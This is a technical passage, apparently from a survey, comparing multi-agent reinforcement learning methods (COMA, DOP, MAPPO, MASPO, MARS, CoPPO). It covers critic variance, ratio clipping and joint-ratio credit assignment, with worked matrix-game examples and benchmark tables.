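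In 50 runs per method, agents with centralised critics and agents with local critics both settled on the third action. A single controller that chose both actions always found the payoff of 11. Separate actors can't use the centralised critic's estimate of which combination is best because each agent's gradient averages the joint values over the teammates' actions.

The two kinds of critic give equal gradients on average, but the variances differ. Lyu and colleagues prove that a centralised critic never gives a lower-variance gradient than a local one when both score actions accurately. Up to a constant, the excess is

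$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}\big(Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big)\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi_i\rVert^2\big]$$

Part of this variance comes from the teammates' actions. In the two-agent game, an exact local critic gives A the value −4 every time, while a centralised one gives it 8 or −12. The rest comes from what the teammates have observed. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which each of two agents sees a random bit and guesses the other's. The team earns 10 if both are right, −10 if both are wrong and 0 otherwise. A local critic gives every guess a value of 0, while the centralised critic's values have a variance of 50.

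These results assume that the critics have converged. Before then, a local critic has to learn its averages from the same noisy returns, so part of the noise moves from the policy update to the value estimates. The 2021 paper therefore presents the choice as a trade-off, in which a centralised critic gives less biased values and local critics give policy updates with less variance. In the 2024 experiments, there was no significant difference on most benchmarks, but local critics did better on tasks that favour stable policies.

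The variance result matters less for IPPO and MAPPO than it seems to. Their critics estimate only V, the value before anyone acts, so an action affects the advantage estimate through the sampled reward. That reward depends on the teammate's action whichever critic the algorithm uses. In the two-agent game, both algorithms subtract −2.32 from the reward, so agent 1's advantage is +10.32 or −9.68 with IPPO's local critic, the same as with MAPPO's shared critic.

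### COMA compares an agent with itself

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proposed a separate advantage for each agent. Their method, COMA, asks how the return would have changed if only agent i had acted differently:

$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'_i}\pi_i(a'_i \mid h_i)\,Q\big(s,(a'_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i})\big)$$

The sum is a baseline that holds the teammates' actions fixed and averages over the agent's own policy. Earlier methods compared the reward with the reward a default action would have produced, which required extra simulation and a sensible default. COMA uses its critic to make the comparison. The critic takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs one value for each action of agent i, so it doesn't need an output for every joint action.

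The baseline subtracts what the teammates would contribute whatever agent i chose. If a distant teammate wins a fight on its own, agent i gets no credit for it. But the baseline adds zero to the expected gradient, so it can't correct a wrong average. In the two-agent game, agent 1's advantage for A becomes +12 or −10.8, and the average is still −1.68. The difference between the two values grows from 20 to 22.8 for A, although it shrinks from 18 to 15.2 for B. The reward depends on whether the actions match, so the teammate contributes little to it alone.

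Foerster and colleagues claim only that training converges to a local optimum, and always playing B is a local optimum. Lyu and colleagues add that the convergence argument holds only when the agents can observe the full state.

COMA also depends heavily on the accuracy of its critic, because it estimates the advantage from a single step. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization*, using a three-agent battle in SMAX, a fast reimplementation of SMAC. They introduced a 5 per cent chance that one agent would stop, and changed only the advantage estimator within the same PPO-style method. With MAPPO's usual estimator, which gave all agents the same advantage, the team won 54 per cent of games. It won only 41 per cent with COMA's, even though COMA's advantage penalised the faulty agent slightly more than its teammates.

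Kim and colleagues' own estimator keeps the counterfactual baseline but sums errors over many steps, as MAPPO does. Its win rate was 60 per cent, or 63 per cent when it also reused older data. These figures come from one small task, but they suggest that the weakness comes more from the one-step estimate than from the baseline. Coordinated PPO (CoPPO), which clips a product of ratios, also uses the counterfactual advantage.

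### DOP removes the teammates from the score

DOP, short for decomposed off-policy policy gradient, replaces the joint critic with a weighted sum of one critic per agent:

$$Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_i k_i(\mathbf{h})\,Q_i(\mathbf{h},a_i) + b(\mathbf{h}), \qquad k_i \ge 0$$

Networks produce the weights $k_i$ and the offset b, and the individual critics learn only from the team's reward. When agent i compares its actions, the terms for the other agents cancel, so its update depends on $k_i Q_i(\mathbf{h},a_i)$ and not on its teammates' sampled actions, which removes the noise those actions would add.

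The tradeoff is that DOP cannot represent how actions combine. Wang and colleagues prove that each converged $Q_i$ ranks an agent's actions by their average values over the teammates' current policies. This ranking is wrong in the two-agent game. The table shows the decomposed critic with the smallest squared error when each agent plays A with probability 0.4.

| Joint action | True return | Decomposed critic |
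|---|---|---|
| Both play A | 8 | −5.68 |
| One plays A, one plays B | −12 | −2.88 |
| Both play B | 6 | −0.08 |

The critic ranks the best joint action last. Each agent now gets −1.68 every time it plays A, without the occasional +10.32, so it stops playing A more reliably than before.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated DOP on a game with 3 agents and 14 actions each, in which one combination earns 10 and every other earns −10. DOP had much lower gradient variance than COMA and MADDPG, another method with a centralised critic, and it learned better even though its value estimates were less accurate. But in this game a wrong action earns −10 whatever the teammates do, so the right action always has the highest average. The game therefore tests how well a method copes with noise, but not how well it copes with a misleading average.

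The same limitation may not matter much in larger tasks, and DOP did well on several. On StarCraft maps, Wang and colleagues compared COMA with a version of DOP that used only fresh data and differed from COMA only in its decomposed critic. The DOP version performed better, and on the map so_many_baneling its policies remained stable while COMA's deteriorated after 2 million steps. In another task, five agents received 10 if they all reached a landmark and −10 otherwise. Methods with an ordinary joint critic learned successful behaviour but quickly lost it, whereas DOP kept it.

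Wang and colleagues also prove that small enough DOP updates never lower the return, even though the values are inaccurate. The proof assumes simplified value learning and updates that respect the ranking of the actions, and they note that neural networks may violate the second assumption. Even when the guarantee holds, the return can rise steadily to 6 and stay there, as it does in the two-agent game.

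Chen and colleagues argue that DOP's critic is too limited, and they change the joint values instead. Their method, multi-agent polarization policy gradient (MAPPG), replaces Q with a multiple of $\exp(\alpha(Q - Q_{\text{curr}}))$. Here α sets how strongly the function stretches differences, and $Q_{\text{curr}}$ is the value of the joint action in which each agent makes its most likely choice. In the two-agent game, both agents play B in that joint action, and its value is 6. With α = 1, the transformed values are about 7.4 when both play A, 1 when both play B and almost 0 for a mixture. A then averages about 3.0 and B 0.6, so both agents learn A.

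This corrects the ranking, but the agents' updates no longer follow the gradient of the true expected return, and in the game that return has to fall temporarily. The exponential also magnifies any overestimate by the critic. The proof that MAPPG reaches the global optimum assumes full observability, a single best joint action, and values that stay fixed while the policies improve.

### What a noisy advantage does to a clipped ratio

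MAPPO multiplies each agent's ratio $r_i$ by the joint advantage, so noise from teammates enters every agent's clipped objective. The two-agent game has one state, so all samples of A in agent 1's batch share one ratio. Suppose the batch is large, the teammate played A in exactly 40 per cent of it, and ε = 0.2.

Inside the clip interval, the average gradient for A is −1.68, so the ratio falls. Below 0.8, the samples with an advantage of −9.68 lose their gradient, while those with +10.32 keep theirs and push the ratio back up with an average gradient of 0.4 × 10.32 = 4.13. Given enough gradient steps, the ratio settles at 0.8, and the probability of A drops from 0.4 to 0.32. The weak average gradient therefore moves the policy to the edge of the interval, even though 40 per cent of the samples favour raising the probability of A.

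In a small batch, even the direction of the update is unreliable. In 52 per cent of batches with four samples of A, the teammate plays A at least twice. The average advantage of those samples is then positive, so the update raises the ratio. In larger tasks most histories occur only once, so a single action by a teammate can determine which way the agent's policy moves.

Wijesundara and colleagues argue that clipping removes corrective information from the samples that noisy joint advantages affect most. But the gradient that a clipped sample loses would have pushed the ratio further out, so clipping doesn't discard a correction, though it also doesn't supply one when other samples push the ratio out.

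They also note that the clipping interval is uneven in relative terms. Undoing a fall to 0.8 takes a rise by a factor of 1.25, but the clipped objective gives no further gain for a rise above 1.2. If noise drives a ratio to 0.8 in one round and to 1.2 in the next, the action is left with 96 per cent of its original probability. After ten such pairs of rounds, it has 66 per cent.

### Two penalties that keep the gradient

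Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the clip with a quadratic penalty. Their multi-agent simple policy optimisation (MASPO) gives each agent the objective

$$L = r_iA - \frac{|A|}{2\varepsilon}(r_i-1)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = A - \frac{|A|}{\varepsilon}(r_i-1)$$

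Setting the gradient to zero gives $r_i = 1+\varepsilon$ for a positive advantage and $1-\varepsilon$ for a negative one. The single-agent method *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) introduced this objective because the ratio that maximizes it lies at the edge of the clip interval. Beyond that edge, the gradient changes sign and pulls the ratio back, while PPO's gradient is zero.

For a single sample with ε below 1, a large negative advantage can't outweigh MASPO's penalty and eliminate a useful action, though Wijesundara and colleagues object that it could because the penalty stays finite as $r_i$ approaches 0. The penalty grows in proportion to |A|, so the best ratio remains 1−ε however large the advantage is. As $r_i$ approaches 0 with a negative advantage, the gradient approaches $|A|(1/\varepsilon - 1)$, or 4|A| for ε = 0.2.

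However, the pull is weak when $r_i$ is close to zero, which is when the agent needs it most. The gradient of $r_i$ with respect to the network's weights is $r_i\nabla\log\pi_i$, so the pull on the log-probability is MASPO's gradient with respect to $r_i$ multiplied by $r_i$. This product shrinks to zero as $r_i$ does, and updates from other samples can then easily keep the action's probability close to zero.

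Wijesundara and colleagues built multi-agent ratio symmetry (MARS) to prevent this. They take the geometric mean of MASPO's penalty at r and at 1/r:

$$\sqrt{(r-1)^2\left(\tfrac{1}{r}-1\right)^2} = \frac{(r-1)^2}{r} = r + \frac{1}{r} - 2$$

Doubling a probability now costs as much as halving it. With a weight c on the penalty, the objective and its gradient are

$$L = r_iA - c\left(r_i+\frac{1}{r_i}-2\right), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = A - c\left(1-\frac{1}{r_i^2}\right)$$

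The weight $c = A/(1 - r_{\text{target}}^{-2})$ makes the gradient zero at a chosen target ratio, which is above 1 for positive advantages and below 1 for negative ones. As $r_i$ approaches 0, the term $c/r_i^2$ outgrows any finite advantage, the objective goes to −∞, and its gradient goes to +∞. The gradient grows without limit even after multiplication by $r_i$.

The table compares the three gradients for an advantage of −1, with ε = 0.2 and a MARS target of 0.8. The last two columns give the pull on the log-probability.

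| $r_i$ | Clip | MASPO | MARS | MASPO, log-probability | MARS, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.58 | −0.45 | −0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1.5 | +4.3 | +0.75 | +2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | +3.5 | +175 | +0.35 | +17.5 |
| 0.01 | 0 | +3.95 | +17,775 | +0.04 | +178 |
| approaching 0 | 0 | +4 | +∞ | 0 | +∞ |

In practice the pull stays finite because Wijesundara and colleagues cap the size of the whole gradient during training. For ratios far above 1, MASPO has the stronger pull instead. With an advantage of +1 and a target ratio of 1.2, the gradient at $r_i$ = 3 is −9 for MASPO and −1.9 for MARS.

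Both penalties also respond to disagreement between samples. In the two-agent game, their strength depends on the size of the individual advantages, about 10 for A, while the pressure to change the ratio depends on their much smaller average. With the same large batch as before, MASPO's objective is highest at a ratio of about 0.965, whereas the clip let the ratio fall to 0.8. MARS with targets of 0.8 and 1.2 gives almost the same result. The agents abandon A more slowly, but they still abandon it, because neither penalty changes the advantage.

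### How the penalties performed

Selmonaj and colleagues tested MASPO in simulated dogfights, in which a commander policy tells each aircraft to attack, engage or defend. MASPO won 90 per cent of three-against-three fights and MAPPO won 88 per cent. The figures were 87 and 82 per cent for five against five, and 83 and 80 per cent for ten against ten. Each figure averages 1,000 fights, which doesn't capture how much results vary between training runs. The aircraft also received individual rewards, so this was a mild test of the problems that a shared reward creates.

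Wijesundara and colleagues compared all three methods on 47 cooperative tasks in eight environments, with ten training runs per task. The scores below are averages of the middle half of the results, with each task's returns scaled from 0 to 1.

| Environment | MAPPO | MASPO | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AeroJAX (air combat) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Connector (routing) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| JaxNav (robot navigation) | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
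| MPE (moving particles) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| PaxMen (maze exploration) | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| RWARE (warehouse robots) | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Search and Rescue | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| SMAX (StarCraft-like battles) | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

MARS was significantly better than both baselines in six environments. It only matched MAPPO on Connector and MASPO on JaxNav, where MAPPO was close behind. Its largest gains were in PaxMen and RWARE, where rewards are sparse and agents must keep trying actions that rarely earn any at first. That fits the purpose of the barrier near zero. MASPO scored below MAPPO in five environments, so restoring the gradient outside the interval is not enough by itself.

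The comparison favoured MARS in tuning. MARS had 80 trials per task and could use upper targets as high as 10 and lower ones down to 0.1, while MAPPO and MASPO had 40 trials and could use only ε = 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. Wijesundara and colleagues therefore ran ablations, which change one part of a method at a time, on an eight-against-eight AeroJAX battle and a four-robot JaxNav task. They gave MAPPO and MASPO separate upper and lower limits and the same search range as MARS, and trained for about a billion steps.

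MARS still had higher or more stable returns. The lowest ratios drifted downwards in both altered baselines, and MASPO's highest ratios also spiked, especially in AeroJAX. MARS's ratios stayed stable even when its targets had to be reciprocals, such as 0.5 and 2. With targets at equal distances from 1, as in PPO, it remained stable but learned more slowly. The penalty's shape therefore seems to explain the stability, while the freedom to choose the targets mainly affects learning speed.

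However, both ablation tasks have continuous actions, while agents in PaxMen and RWARE choose from a few discrete ones, so part of the large gains in PaxMen and RWARE could still come from the wider range of limits. Wijesundara and colleagues prove their results for one sample's ratio at a time, and they do not claim convergence or monotonic improvement for the team.

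## Clipping the joint ratio, and how some agents lose room to update

MAPPO, MASPO and MARS limit each agent's ratio separately, but they don't limit the joint ratio, which is the product of all the agents' ratios. *Coordinated Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced Coordinated PPO (CoPPO), which clips the joint ratio. All agents then share a single allowance for change on each sample, so an agent can learn little from a sample if its teammates have used most of that allowance.

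### From a joint bound to a clipped joint ratio

CoPPO's theory treats the team as a single agent that chooses joint actions. As in TRPO, the surrogate $L_\pi(\tilde\pi)$ keeps the old state distribution, and the theory has to limit its distance from the true return. Let $\alpha_i$ be the square root of half the largest KL divergence between agent i's old and new policies, which is never smaller than their total variation. The two policies can then draw their actions so that they agree with probability at least $1-\alpha_i$. Because the agents act independently, the old and new teams choose the same joint action with probability at least $P = \prod_i(1-\alpha_i)$. With ξ again the largest absolute advantage, Wu and colleagues prove that

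$$|J(\tilde\pi) - L_\pi(\tilde\pi)| \le 4\xi\left[\frac{1-\gamma P}{1-\gamma} - 1\right] = \frac{4\gamma\xi\,(1-P)}{1-\gamma}$$

The possible error grows with each agent's change and with team size. If each $\alpha_i$ is 0.01, then 1−P is about 0.05 for 5 agents and 0.24 for 27.

As in TRPO, a team that always maximised the surrogate minus this error would never get worse. But with γ above 0.5, it would also never change its policies, because the surrogate can rise by at most $2\xi(1-P)/(1-\gamma)$ and the error subtracted from it is 2γ times that amount.

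The weakness comes from the last line of the proof. The line before it limits the error to

$$\frac{4\gamma\xi\,(1-P)^2}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma P)}$$

which shrinks with the square of a small change. With γ = 0.99, this version can guarantee an improvement as long as 1−P stays below about 0.01, or about 0.002 per agent in a team of five. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Order Matters*, rederive CoPPO's bound in a form that is also quadratic for small changes. Their bound for MAPPO shrinks only in proportion to the change, so the joint ratio does have better theoretical support than separate ratios.

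Computing ξ and $\alpha_i$ would require a search over all observations and actions, so Wu and colleagues replace the bound's subtracted term with a limit on each agent's policy change. They then replace those N limits with PPO's clipped objective, using the joint ratio $r = \prod_j r_j$ and the joint advantage A.

The clip restricts policy changes less than the limits it replaces. If two agents have ratios of 2 and 0.5 on a sample, their joint ratio is 1 and the clip has no effect. If the joint ratio stayed inside the interval for every possible joint action, no agent's policy could move far, but a batch contains only a small fraction of those actions. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions in every state.

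### From one objective to one per agent

The joint objective gives all agents the same advantage. To score them separately, Wu and colleagues assume that the joint advantage is a weighted sum of COMA's counterfactual advantages, $A = \sum_i c_i A_i$, with no negative weights. They then give each agent its own objective:

$$L_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(r_{-i}\,r_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{-i}\,r_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)\big], \qquad r_{-i} = \prod_{j\ne i} r_j$$

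The proof of this step, in the appendix to Wu and colleagues, exchanges a maximum and a sum. With $\theta_i$ for the parameters of agent i's policy, it states that

$$\max_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N} \sum_i c_i\, r A_i = \sum_i c_i \max_{\theta_i} r A_i$$

This is not valid because every term contains the joint ratio r, which depends on all the agents' parameters. It would be valid if each term depended on only one agent's parameters, just as one can maximise f(x) + g(y) by choosing x and y separately.

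A single sample with two agents shows how the exchange can fail. Let both weights be 1, with $A_1 = +3$ and $A_2 = -1$, so the joint advantage is +2. The joint objective rises when either agent makes its action more likely, but agent 2's own objective rises when it makes its action less likely, so its update lowers the joint objective. The agents' ratios can also move apart without triggering the clip, because agent 1 keeps raising its ratio and agent 2 keeps lowering its own as long as the joint ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2.

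The assumption that the weights are non-negative can also fail. In the two-agent game with rewards of 8, 6 and −12, suppose both agents have learned to play A with probability 0.99, for an average return of 7.60. If both happen to play B, the joint advantage is 6 − 7.60 = −1.60. Each agent's counterfactual advantage is about +17.8, because the team would have received −12 if that agent alone had switched to A. No non-negative weights can combine two positive advantages into a negative one. The separate objectives therefore make this joint action more likely, although the joint objective makes it less likely.

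The separate objectives start in the right direction. *MA-FPPO* (2026) proves that surrogates built from the joint ratio and from per-agent ratios have the same gradient at the old policy, where every ratio is 1. Neither the counterfactual baseline nor the clip changes that gradient on average. The approaches differ only after the policies have moved, and from then on CoPPO's improvement theorem does not cover the objectives its agents maximise.

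### How an agent runs out of room

For a positive advantage, agent i loses its gradient once $r_{-i}r_i$ reaches 1+ε, where $r_{-i}$ is the product of its teammates' ratios, so it can raise its own ratio only to $(1+\varepsilon)/r_{-i}$. With three agents and ε = 0.2, if two have ratios of 1.09 and 1.10, their product is 1.199 and the third agent's limit is 1.2/1.199, or about 1.001. If that product were 0.85, the limit would be about 1.41. MAPPO's limit would be 1.2 in both cases.

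Wu and colleagues warn that agents may therefore get "unequal opportunities to update their policies", which leaves some of them exploring much less than others. The effect varies by sample, because the teammates' product is calculated for one joint action in one situation. In the next sample, the same teammates' actions may have become less likely, which gives the third agent extra room to raise its ratio. The effect also reverses when the advantage is negative, because a higher teammates' product then gives the agent more room to lower its ratio. With a product of 1.199 it can lower its ratio to 0.67, but with a product of 0.85 it can lower it only to 0.94. An agent falls behind over a whole batch only if its teammates keep using up the clipping range in the direction it needs. This is plausible after successful joint actions, which tend to push all the ratios up.

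On a sample where every agent has a positive advantage, the clip stops all of them at the same moment, but some may have moved much further than others by then. In the example, the three agents have moved by 9, 10 and 0.1 per cent. The third agent's policy can still change through other samples.

### Which agents get ahead

Agents with larger gradients move further before the joint ratio reaches its limit. If agent 1's log-ratio grows three times as fast as agent 2's, their individual ratios are about 1.15 and 1.05 when the joint ratio reaches 1.2.

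Gradients tend to be larger for undecided agents. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions, with probabilities given by a softmax over their scores. A plain gradient step on the scores raises an action's log-probability 25 times as fast when its probability is 0.5 as when it is 0.9. The confident agent needs little room anyway, since its ratio for that action can't exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11. An uneven split does more harm when an agent is slow for another reason, such as when its network has not yet learned to recognise the situation.

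The order of the updates can also matter. CoPPO's pseudocode goes through the agents from 1 to N in every epoch, but it doesn't specify whether the ratios are recomputed after each agent's step. If they are, agents updated earlier have an advantage when steps are large. If each step raises an agent's ratio by 5 per cent, the joint ratio is 1.16 after three agents and 1.22 after four, which is past the clipping limit, so a fifth agent gets no gradient. The order hardly matters when steps are small. At 0.5 per cent per step, five agents take 37 steps to pass the limit, with eight each for agents 1 and 2 and seven each for the others.

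According to *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, CoPPO inherits MAPPO's shared network, so a step for one agent also changes the other agents' policies. An agent that has lost its gradient on a sample therefore still changes, in a direction determined by its teammates' gradients.

An uneven split isn't always a disadvantage. When clipping the joint ratio beat separate clipping on SMAC, Sun and colleagues suggested that dividing the trust region equally among agents may be an ineffective way to enforce it.

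### Bad joint actions that have become more likely

The joint ratio also scales the gradients. For a sample that the clip doesn't affect, the gradient with respect to the log-probability of agent i's action is the joint ratio times $A_i$. The clip keeps this ratio at or below 1.2 if the advantage is positive, but the ratio has no upper limit if the advantage is negative, because PPO keeps the full gradient when a bad action has become more likely.

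Suppose a bad joint action has become three times as likely because the product of the teammates' ratios is 3, while the agent's own ratio is still 1. The agent's gradient is then three times as large as in MAPPO, and it can lower its ratio to 0.8/3, or about 0.27, before clipping stops the update. The team needs to make the joint action less likely, but this agent has not contributed to the rise, and its own action may be fine with other teammates' actions.

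### The variance of a product of ratios

Teammates' ratios also add noise, since their product differs from sample to sample. Wu and colleagues prove that the variance of the product is at least as large as the product of the variances:

$$\text{Var}\Big[\prod_{j\ne i} r_j\Big] \ge \prod_{j\ne i}\text{Var}[r_j]$$

They conclude that the variance grows at least exponentially with the number of agents. This doesn't follow from the inequality alone when the individual variances are below 1. For nine teammates with a variance of 0.04 each, the right-hand side is $0.04^9$, or about $3 \times 10^{-13}$, and it shrinks with each additional teammate.

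Zhao and Li (2026), in *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, give the exact formula. Under the old policy, each ratio averages 1, because the old probabilities cancel and the new ones sum to 1. A ratio with variance $v_j$ therefore has an average square of $1+v_j$. For agents that act independently, the average squares multiply, so

$$\text{Var}\Big[\prod_{j\ne i} r_j\Big] = \prod_{j\ne i}(1+v_j) - 1$$

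If nine teammates' ratios each have a variance of 0.04, the variance of their product is $1.04^9 - 1$, or 0.42. This variance grows exponentially with the number of teammates, though slowly at first when the individual variances are small. The table compares 0.04, the variance of a ratio equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2, with 0.0006, roughly what Zhao and Li measured per update under ordinary PPO settings.

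| Teammates | Variance of the product, 0.0006 each | Variance of the product, 0.04 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.005 | 0.42 |
| 26 | 0.016 | 1.8 |
| 99 | 0.061 | 48 |

High variance also leaves agents less room to update. Suppose nine teammates each have a ratio of 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability. The product of their ratios lies between 0.8 and 1.2 on only 25 per cent of samples. It is above 1.2 on another 25 per cent, where an agent with a positive advantage has no gradient even before its first step. It is below 0.8 on the remaining 50 per cent, where an agent with a negative advantage likewise has no gradient.

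Zhao and Li observed this in four kinds of synthetic cooperative games. At ordinary settings, the clip almost never affected the joint ratio in teams of up to 160 agents. When they raised the learning rate from 0.003 to 0.15 and cut the batch size from 64 to 16, the share of samples with a clipped joint ratio rose steadily with team size, to between 20 and 45 per cent in the largest teams, while the clip never affected per-agent ratios. The number of agents therefore matters mainly when each update is large.

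### Double clipping

Wu and colleagues address both the noise and the unequal opportunities by clipping the teammates' product before it enters the objective:

$$L_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(g\,r_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(g\,r_i,\,1-\varepsilon_1,\,1+\varepsilon_1)\,A_i\big)\big], \qquad g = \text{clip}(r_{-i},\,1-\varepsilon_2,\,1+\varepsilon_2)$$

Because the inner threshold $\varepsilon_2$ is smaller than the outer threshold $\varepsilon_1$, agent i always has some room to update, whatever its teammates do. It can raise its ratio to at least $(1+\varepsilon_1)/(1+\varepsilon_2)$ when the advantage is positive, and lower it to $(1-\varepsilon_1)/(1-\varepsilon_2)$ or further when the advantage is negative. With $\varepsilon_1 = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon_2 = 0.1$, these limits are about 1.09 and 0.89.

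The table shows how far an agent can go with a single clip at 0.2 and with double clipping at 0.2 and 0.1.

| Teammates' product | Highest ratio, single clip | Highest ratio, double clip | Lowest ratio, single clip | Lowest ratio, double clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.199 | 1.001 | 1.09 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 3.00 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

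The highest ratios apply to positive advantages and the lowest to negative ones. With a single clip and a product of 3, the highest ratio is below 1, so an agent that hasn't moved yet gets no gradient. With double clipping, teammates can magnify a gradient by a factor of at most 1.1 in this row, instead of 3. Double clipping also stops the drift in the earlier example with advantages of +3 and −1, because agent 1 loses its gradient by the time its ratio rises to 1.33, and agent 2 by the time its ratio falls to 0.73.

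But double clipping removes the limit on the joint ratio. In the three-agent example, the joint ratio can reach 1.199 × 1.09, or about 1.31. Every agent's own ratio can reach 1.09 whatever its teammates do, so in a team of 27 the joint ratio can exceed 10, almost as high as when agents clip their own ratios at 1.1. As $\varepsilon_2$ approaches zero, g approaches 1 and only the agent's own ratio matters, as in MAPPO.

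Deheng Ye, a co-author of the CoPPO paper, had earlier worked with others on a similar method for controlling noise from distributed training, which clipped a single agent's entire ratio. CoPPO's inner clip applies only to the product of the teammates' ratios, which worked better in a test than clipping each ratio before multiplying. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* criticises double clipping as closely tied to PPO's implementation and having little theoretical support. CoPPO's improvement theorem indeed does not cover the inner clip.

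### Teammates' ratios as credit assignment

Wu and colleagues also see a benefit in the product of the teammates' ratios, which they call dynamic credit assignment. COMA evaluates an agent's action while holding its teammates' sampled actions fixed, although the teammates may soon stop taking those actions. CoPPO in effect replaces $A_i$ with $r_{-i}A_i$, which changes from epoch to epoch. The agent takes a larger step than in MAPPO when its teammates have become more likely to repeat their actions, which puts the product above 1, and a smaller step when they have become less likely to, because the sample is then a weaker guide to what they will do.

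In the two-agent game, when each agent plays A with probability 0.4, agent 1's average advantage for A is −1.68. Suppose agent 2 raises its probability of A to 0.48 during the round. A is now the better choice for agent 1, but MAPPO keeps using −1.68 until the team collects new data. Weighting the counterfactual advantages by agent 2's ratios (1.2 for A and 0.87 for B) gives an average of +0.14, so agent 1 switches to raising its probability of A within the same batch.

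With an inner threshold of 0.1, those ratios become 1.1 and 0.9, and the average is −0.55, so agent 1 still moves away from A, but more slowly. Wu and colleagues describe this trade-off, in which a small $\varepsilon_2$ reduces the noise but also removes information about what the teammates have learned. If agent 2 instead lowers its probability of A to 0.32, the unclipped average falls to −3.50, and the weighting makes agent 1 abandon the best joint action even faster.

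### The penalty game

Wu and colleagues tested CoPPO on a difficult version of the penalty game, a standard coordination test. Each of four agents chooses one of nine actions. The team earns 50 if all four match, −50 if exactly three match and −40 otherwise. The game is difficult because random play produces a full match only once in 729 attempts on average, and three matching actions earn the worst reward. If one agent explores while the other three agree, the three should change little, because they are already close to a good solution.

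Over 100 runs of 10,000 steps, CoPPO earned clearly higher average rewards than COMA, MAPPO and DOP. The averages in the plot lie roughly between −40 and −5, so even the best method was far below 50. If every failure gave a reward of −40, an average of −5 would mean the agents matched about 39 per cent of the time.

After each near miss, Wu and colleagues also averaged the advantages of the three matching agents. CoPPO's average was closest to zero and moved closer still over the eight epochs of an update, as the credit-assignment account predicts. The comparison is somewhat uneven because only CoPPO's figures include the teammates' ratios. CoPPO also had the lowest gradient variance of the four methods. In six further matrix games with four agents and nine actions, it performed best in almost all.

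The threshold ablation kept $\varepsilon_1$ at 0.2 and compared three values of $\varepsilon_2$ with no inner clip. The right-hand columns give the room to update that each value guarantees.

| Inner threshold | Guaranteed upward room | Guaranteed downward room |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.14 | 0.84 |
| 0.10 | 1.09 | 0.89 |
| 0.15 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| None | None | None |

Double clipping reduced the gradient variance, and an intermediate threshold gave the best rewards. The same pattern appeared on two SMAC maps, 3s_vs_3z and 3s5z. Wu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.10 in their main comparison.

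### Results on StarCraft maps

On SMAC, Wu and colleagues compared CoPPO with COMA, MAPPO, DOP and two methods that learn action values instead of explicit policies, QMIX and QTRAN. They used six training runs on easy maps and eight on harder ones. CoPPO outperformed the others on most maps, particularly on 3s5z, 10m_vs_11m and MMM2, and its results varied less between runs. On MMM, it only matched MAPPO.

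These experiments do not isolate the effect of the joint ratio. The SMAC version of CoPPO estimates state values, not the action values that COMA's counterfactual advantage requires, and it combines the agents' advantages using a separate network with nonnegative weights. Wu and colleagues compared this network with a plain sum and credited it with representing the joint advantage better. They also replaced MAPPO's hand-designed critic input with SMAC's global state plus the agent's own observation to give all methods similar information. MAPPO is sensitive to its critic input, so the change may have weakened it.

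An independent comparison found a smaller advantage. In *Order Matters*, Wang and colleagues rebuilt both algorithms on MAPPO's code and tuned them the same way. The table gives median win rates in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Map | MAPPO | CoPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 84.4 (4.4) | 92.2 (2.4) |
| 10m_vs_11m | 93.8 (18.7) | 96.9 (2.6) |
| 6h_vs_8z | 87.5 (1.5) | 90.6 (0.8) |
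| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 82.8 (19.2) | 84.4 (2.9) |
| MMM2 | 90.6 (8.9) | 90.6 (6.9) |
| 27m_vs_30m | 93.8 (3.8) | 93.8 (2.2) |
| Average of nine maps | 88.7 (7.0) | 90.5 (2.6) |

CoPPO was ahead on four of the nine maps and level on five. Except on 3s5z, the leads are small (3.1 points is one game in 32). The difference in stability is larger, and Wang and colleagues attribute it to clipping joint ratios. In a five-a-side football simulation, where each agent had its own network, CoPPO's team averaged 4.4 goals and MAPPO's averaged 2.0.

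### Missing measurements of inequality

None of these experiments directly measured unequal update opportunities. Rewards, win rates and gradient variance describe the team as a whole. The advantages from the penalty game are averaged over three agents, which would hide a case where most of the change came from one agent. Zhao and Li counted how often the joint ratio left the clip interval, but did not measure how far each agent had moved by then.

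A direct test would record, for every agent in each round, the share of samples left with zero gradient by clipping and the KL divergence between the agent's old and new policies. Comparing these with and without the inner clip would show whether double clipping makes updates more equal across agents. The threshold ablation can't show this, because a smaller $\varepsilon_2$ both reduces noise and guarantees more room to update, and either effect could explain the better results.

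## Whether teammates' ratios belong in an agent's update

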